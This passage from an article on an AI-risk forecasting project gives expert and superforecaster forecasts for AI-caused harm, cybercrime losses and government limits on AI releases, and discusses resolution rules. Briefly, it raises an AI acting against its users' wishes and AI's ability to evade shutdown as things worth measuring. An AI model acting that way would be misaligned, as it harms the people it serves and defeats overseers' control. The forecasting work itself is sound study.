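| AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage | About 16% by 2031 (experts) or 18% (superforecasters) |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI, $21 billion in 2025 | $35 billion in 2028 if AI progress is slow, $50 billion if rapid (experts) |
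| The US, UK or EU restricts an AI system's first public release on safety grounds | 25% by 2028 (experts), 50% by 2030 (experts and superforecasters) |

(The figures for 2031 multiply each group's probability of the event by 2050 by the one-in-four chance that, if it happens, it comes by 2031.)

The first of these would test who understands AI progress, but it would do little to settle the argument about extinction, because the 2023 participants found that progress in most AI abilities wouldn't much change their estimates. Harm is more relevant, especially if investigators can show whether people misused the AI or the AI acted against their wishes. Cybercrime losses are the easiest to track from year to year, but the recorded total also rises when more victims report their losses.

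The release question shows how much exact wording matters. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The institute didn't count this because the models had already been released. The organisers had set that rule before they knew the outcome. A critic could still call it a technicality, but without such rules each side could claim any event as proof.

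Both camps in the 2023 project said they would learn a lot from seeing their own colleagues change their minds. So it would help if well-known people on each side published, before 2030, how much each possible finding about AI's ability to evade shutdown would change their estimates.
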